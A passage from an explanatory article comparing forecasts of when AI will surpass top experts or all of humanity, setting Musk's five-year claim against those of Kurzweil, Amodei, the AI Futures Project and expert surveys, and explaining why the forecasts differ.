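| Kurzweil | 2024 | Match any person | 2029 | 2029 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | Match the best humans at any task | January 2030 (sum of two medians) | Not comparable |
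| Lifland | April 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 (median) | January 2035 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 (even chance) | 2060 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | Beat the 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 (median) | None |

Only Amodei allows for an earlier date than Musk, and he attaches a condition.

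### The nearest equivalents to Musk's five years

Kurzweil dated a version of the all-humanity threshold two decades before Musk. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he assumed that a brain does 10^16 calculations per second and that there are 10^10 people, which makes 10^26 for humanity. By the early 2030s he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing. One year's new machines would then do

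(10^12 / 10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26

calculations per second, as many as all human brains. This is almost exactly Musk's date, though only for processing power.

Kurzweil was right about the spending, which is reaching $1 trillion several years earlier than he predicted, but much too optimistic about prices. An H100 costs roughly $30,000, so $1,000 buys about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, about 3,000 times less than he expected for the early 2030s. The world's stock of AI chips will reach 10^26 operations per second in about 2035 if it keeps growing at its present rate.

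Kurzweil distinguished this crossing from the singularity, which he put in 2045, when he expected a single year's new machines to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Commentators who compare Musk's 2031 with Kurzweil's 2045 are therefore comparing thresholds that differ by a factor of a billion. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with AI, so by 2045 AI would have no separate humanity to surpass.

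Amodei's "country of geniuses" comes closest to the output meaning. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he imagines 50 million geniuses who think at least ten times as fast as people. They would do at least as much thinking as 500 million geniuses at human speed, while the world employs about nine million researchers. Such a country would probably outdo all human research by 2028, well before Musk's date. It might not outdo all eight billion people at everything, and Amodei doesn't say that it would.

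The AI Futures Project also forecasts superintelligence, which it defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. When the group published its model, Kokotajlo's inputs put superintelligence about one year after the automated coder. The group reported that replacing just one of those inputs with Lifland's lengthened the interval to 1.75 years. With an automated coder in mid-2028, superintelligence would arrive in 2029 or early 2030. The group has since slowed its forecasting model slightly to include the time needed to retrain AI models, which it had left out. An AI could meet this definition and still fall short of humanity as a whole, so Kokotajlo's view is compatible with Musk's 2031 date but doesn't imply it.

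The surveys contain only rough equivalents of AI surpassing all of humanity. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 10%. The expert panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. An AI that surpassed all of humanity would presumably rank near the top. On average, the experts gave level 10 an 11% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups had raised their overall ratings since the summer of 2025, but they would still consider Musk's date very early.

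Five years is typical among forecasters who expect AI to automate its own research soon, and perhaps a little late. It is at least a decade or two earlier than experts in general expect. Musk's forecast is unusual in the gap between the two thresholds. He expects AI to surpass the smartest person almost at once and then take four years to surpass all of humanity, while Kokotajlo expects AI to reach the first threshold later but move from it to the second more quickly.

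### Why the dates differ

Different definitions explain part of the spread, especially in the older surveys, where machines also had to do physical work cheaply. But they cannot explain why Hassabis says 2029 and the expert panel says 2050. Both forecasts are about cognitive work, and the panel's definition is easier to meet, since an AI could satisfy it while failing a tenth of the tasks and without matching any top expert. If the two agreed about the pace of progress, the panel should have given the earlier date.

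Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree more about the bottlenecks. Their dates for superintelligence differ because they make different assumptions about how quickly AI improves at choosing good experiments. Lifland also allows for a shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He made similar allowances when an earlier version of the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He said 2030 instead, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

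Governments could also slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while Musk's has no such condition. Sanders reports that in the December podcast, Altman called for limits on "how fast and how far" AI may improve itself. If governments imposed such limits and AI did not surpass humanity until 2040, Musk's forecast would have been wrong, but the AI Futures Project's forecasts would not have applied.

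The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust a trend. Recent results favour forecasters who extrapolated, but a 2025 survey supports them less than might be expected. Participants predicted that year's AI progress and gave a date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Their median date was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They were about right on benchmarks and underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected such an AI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do everything else.
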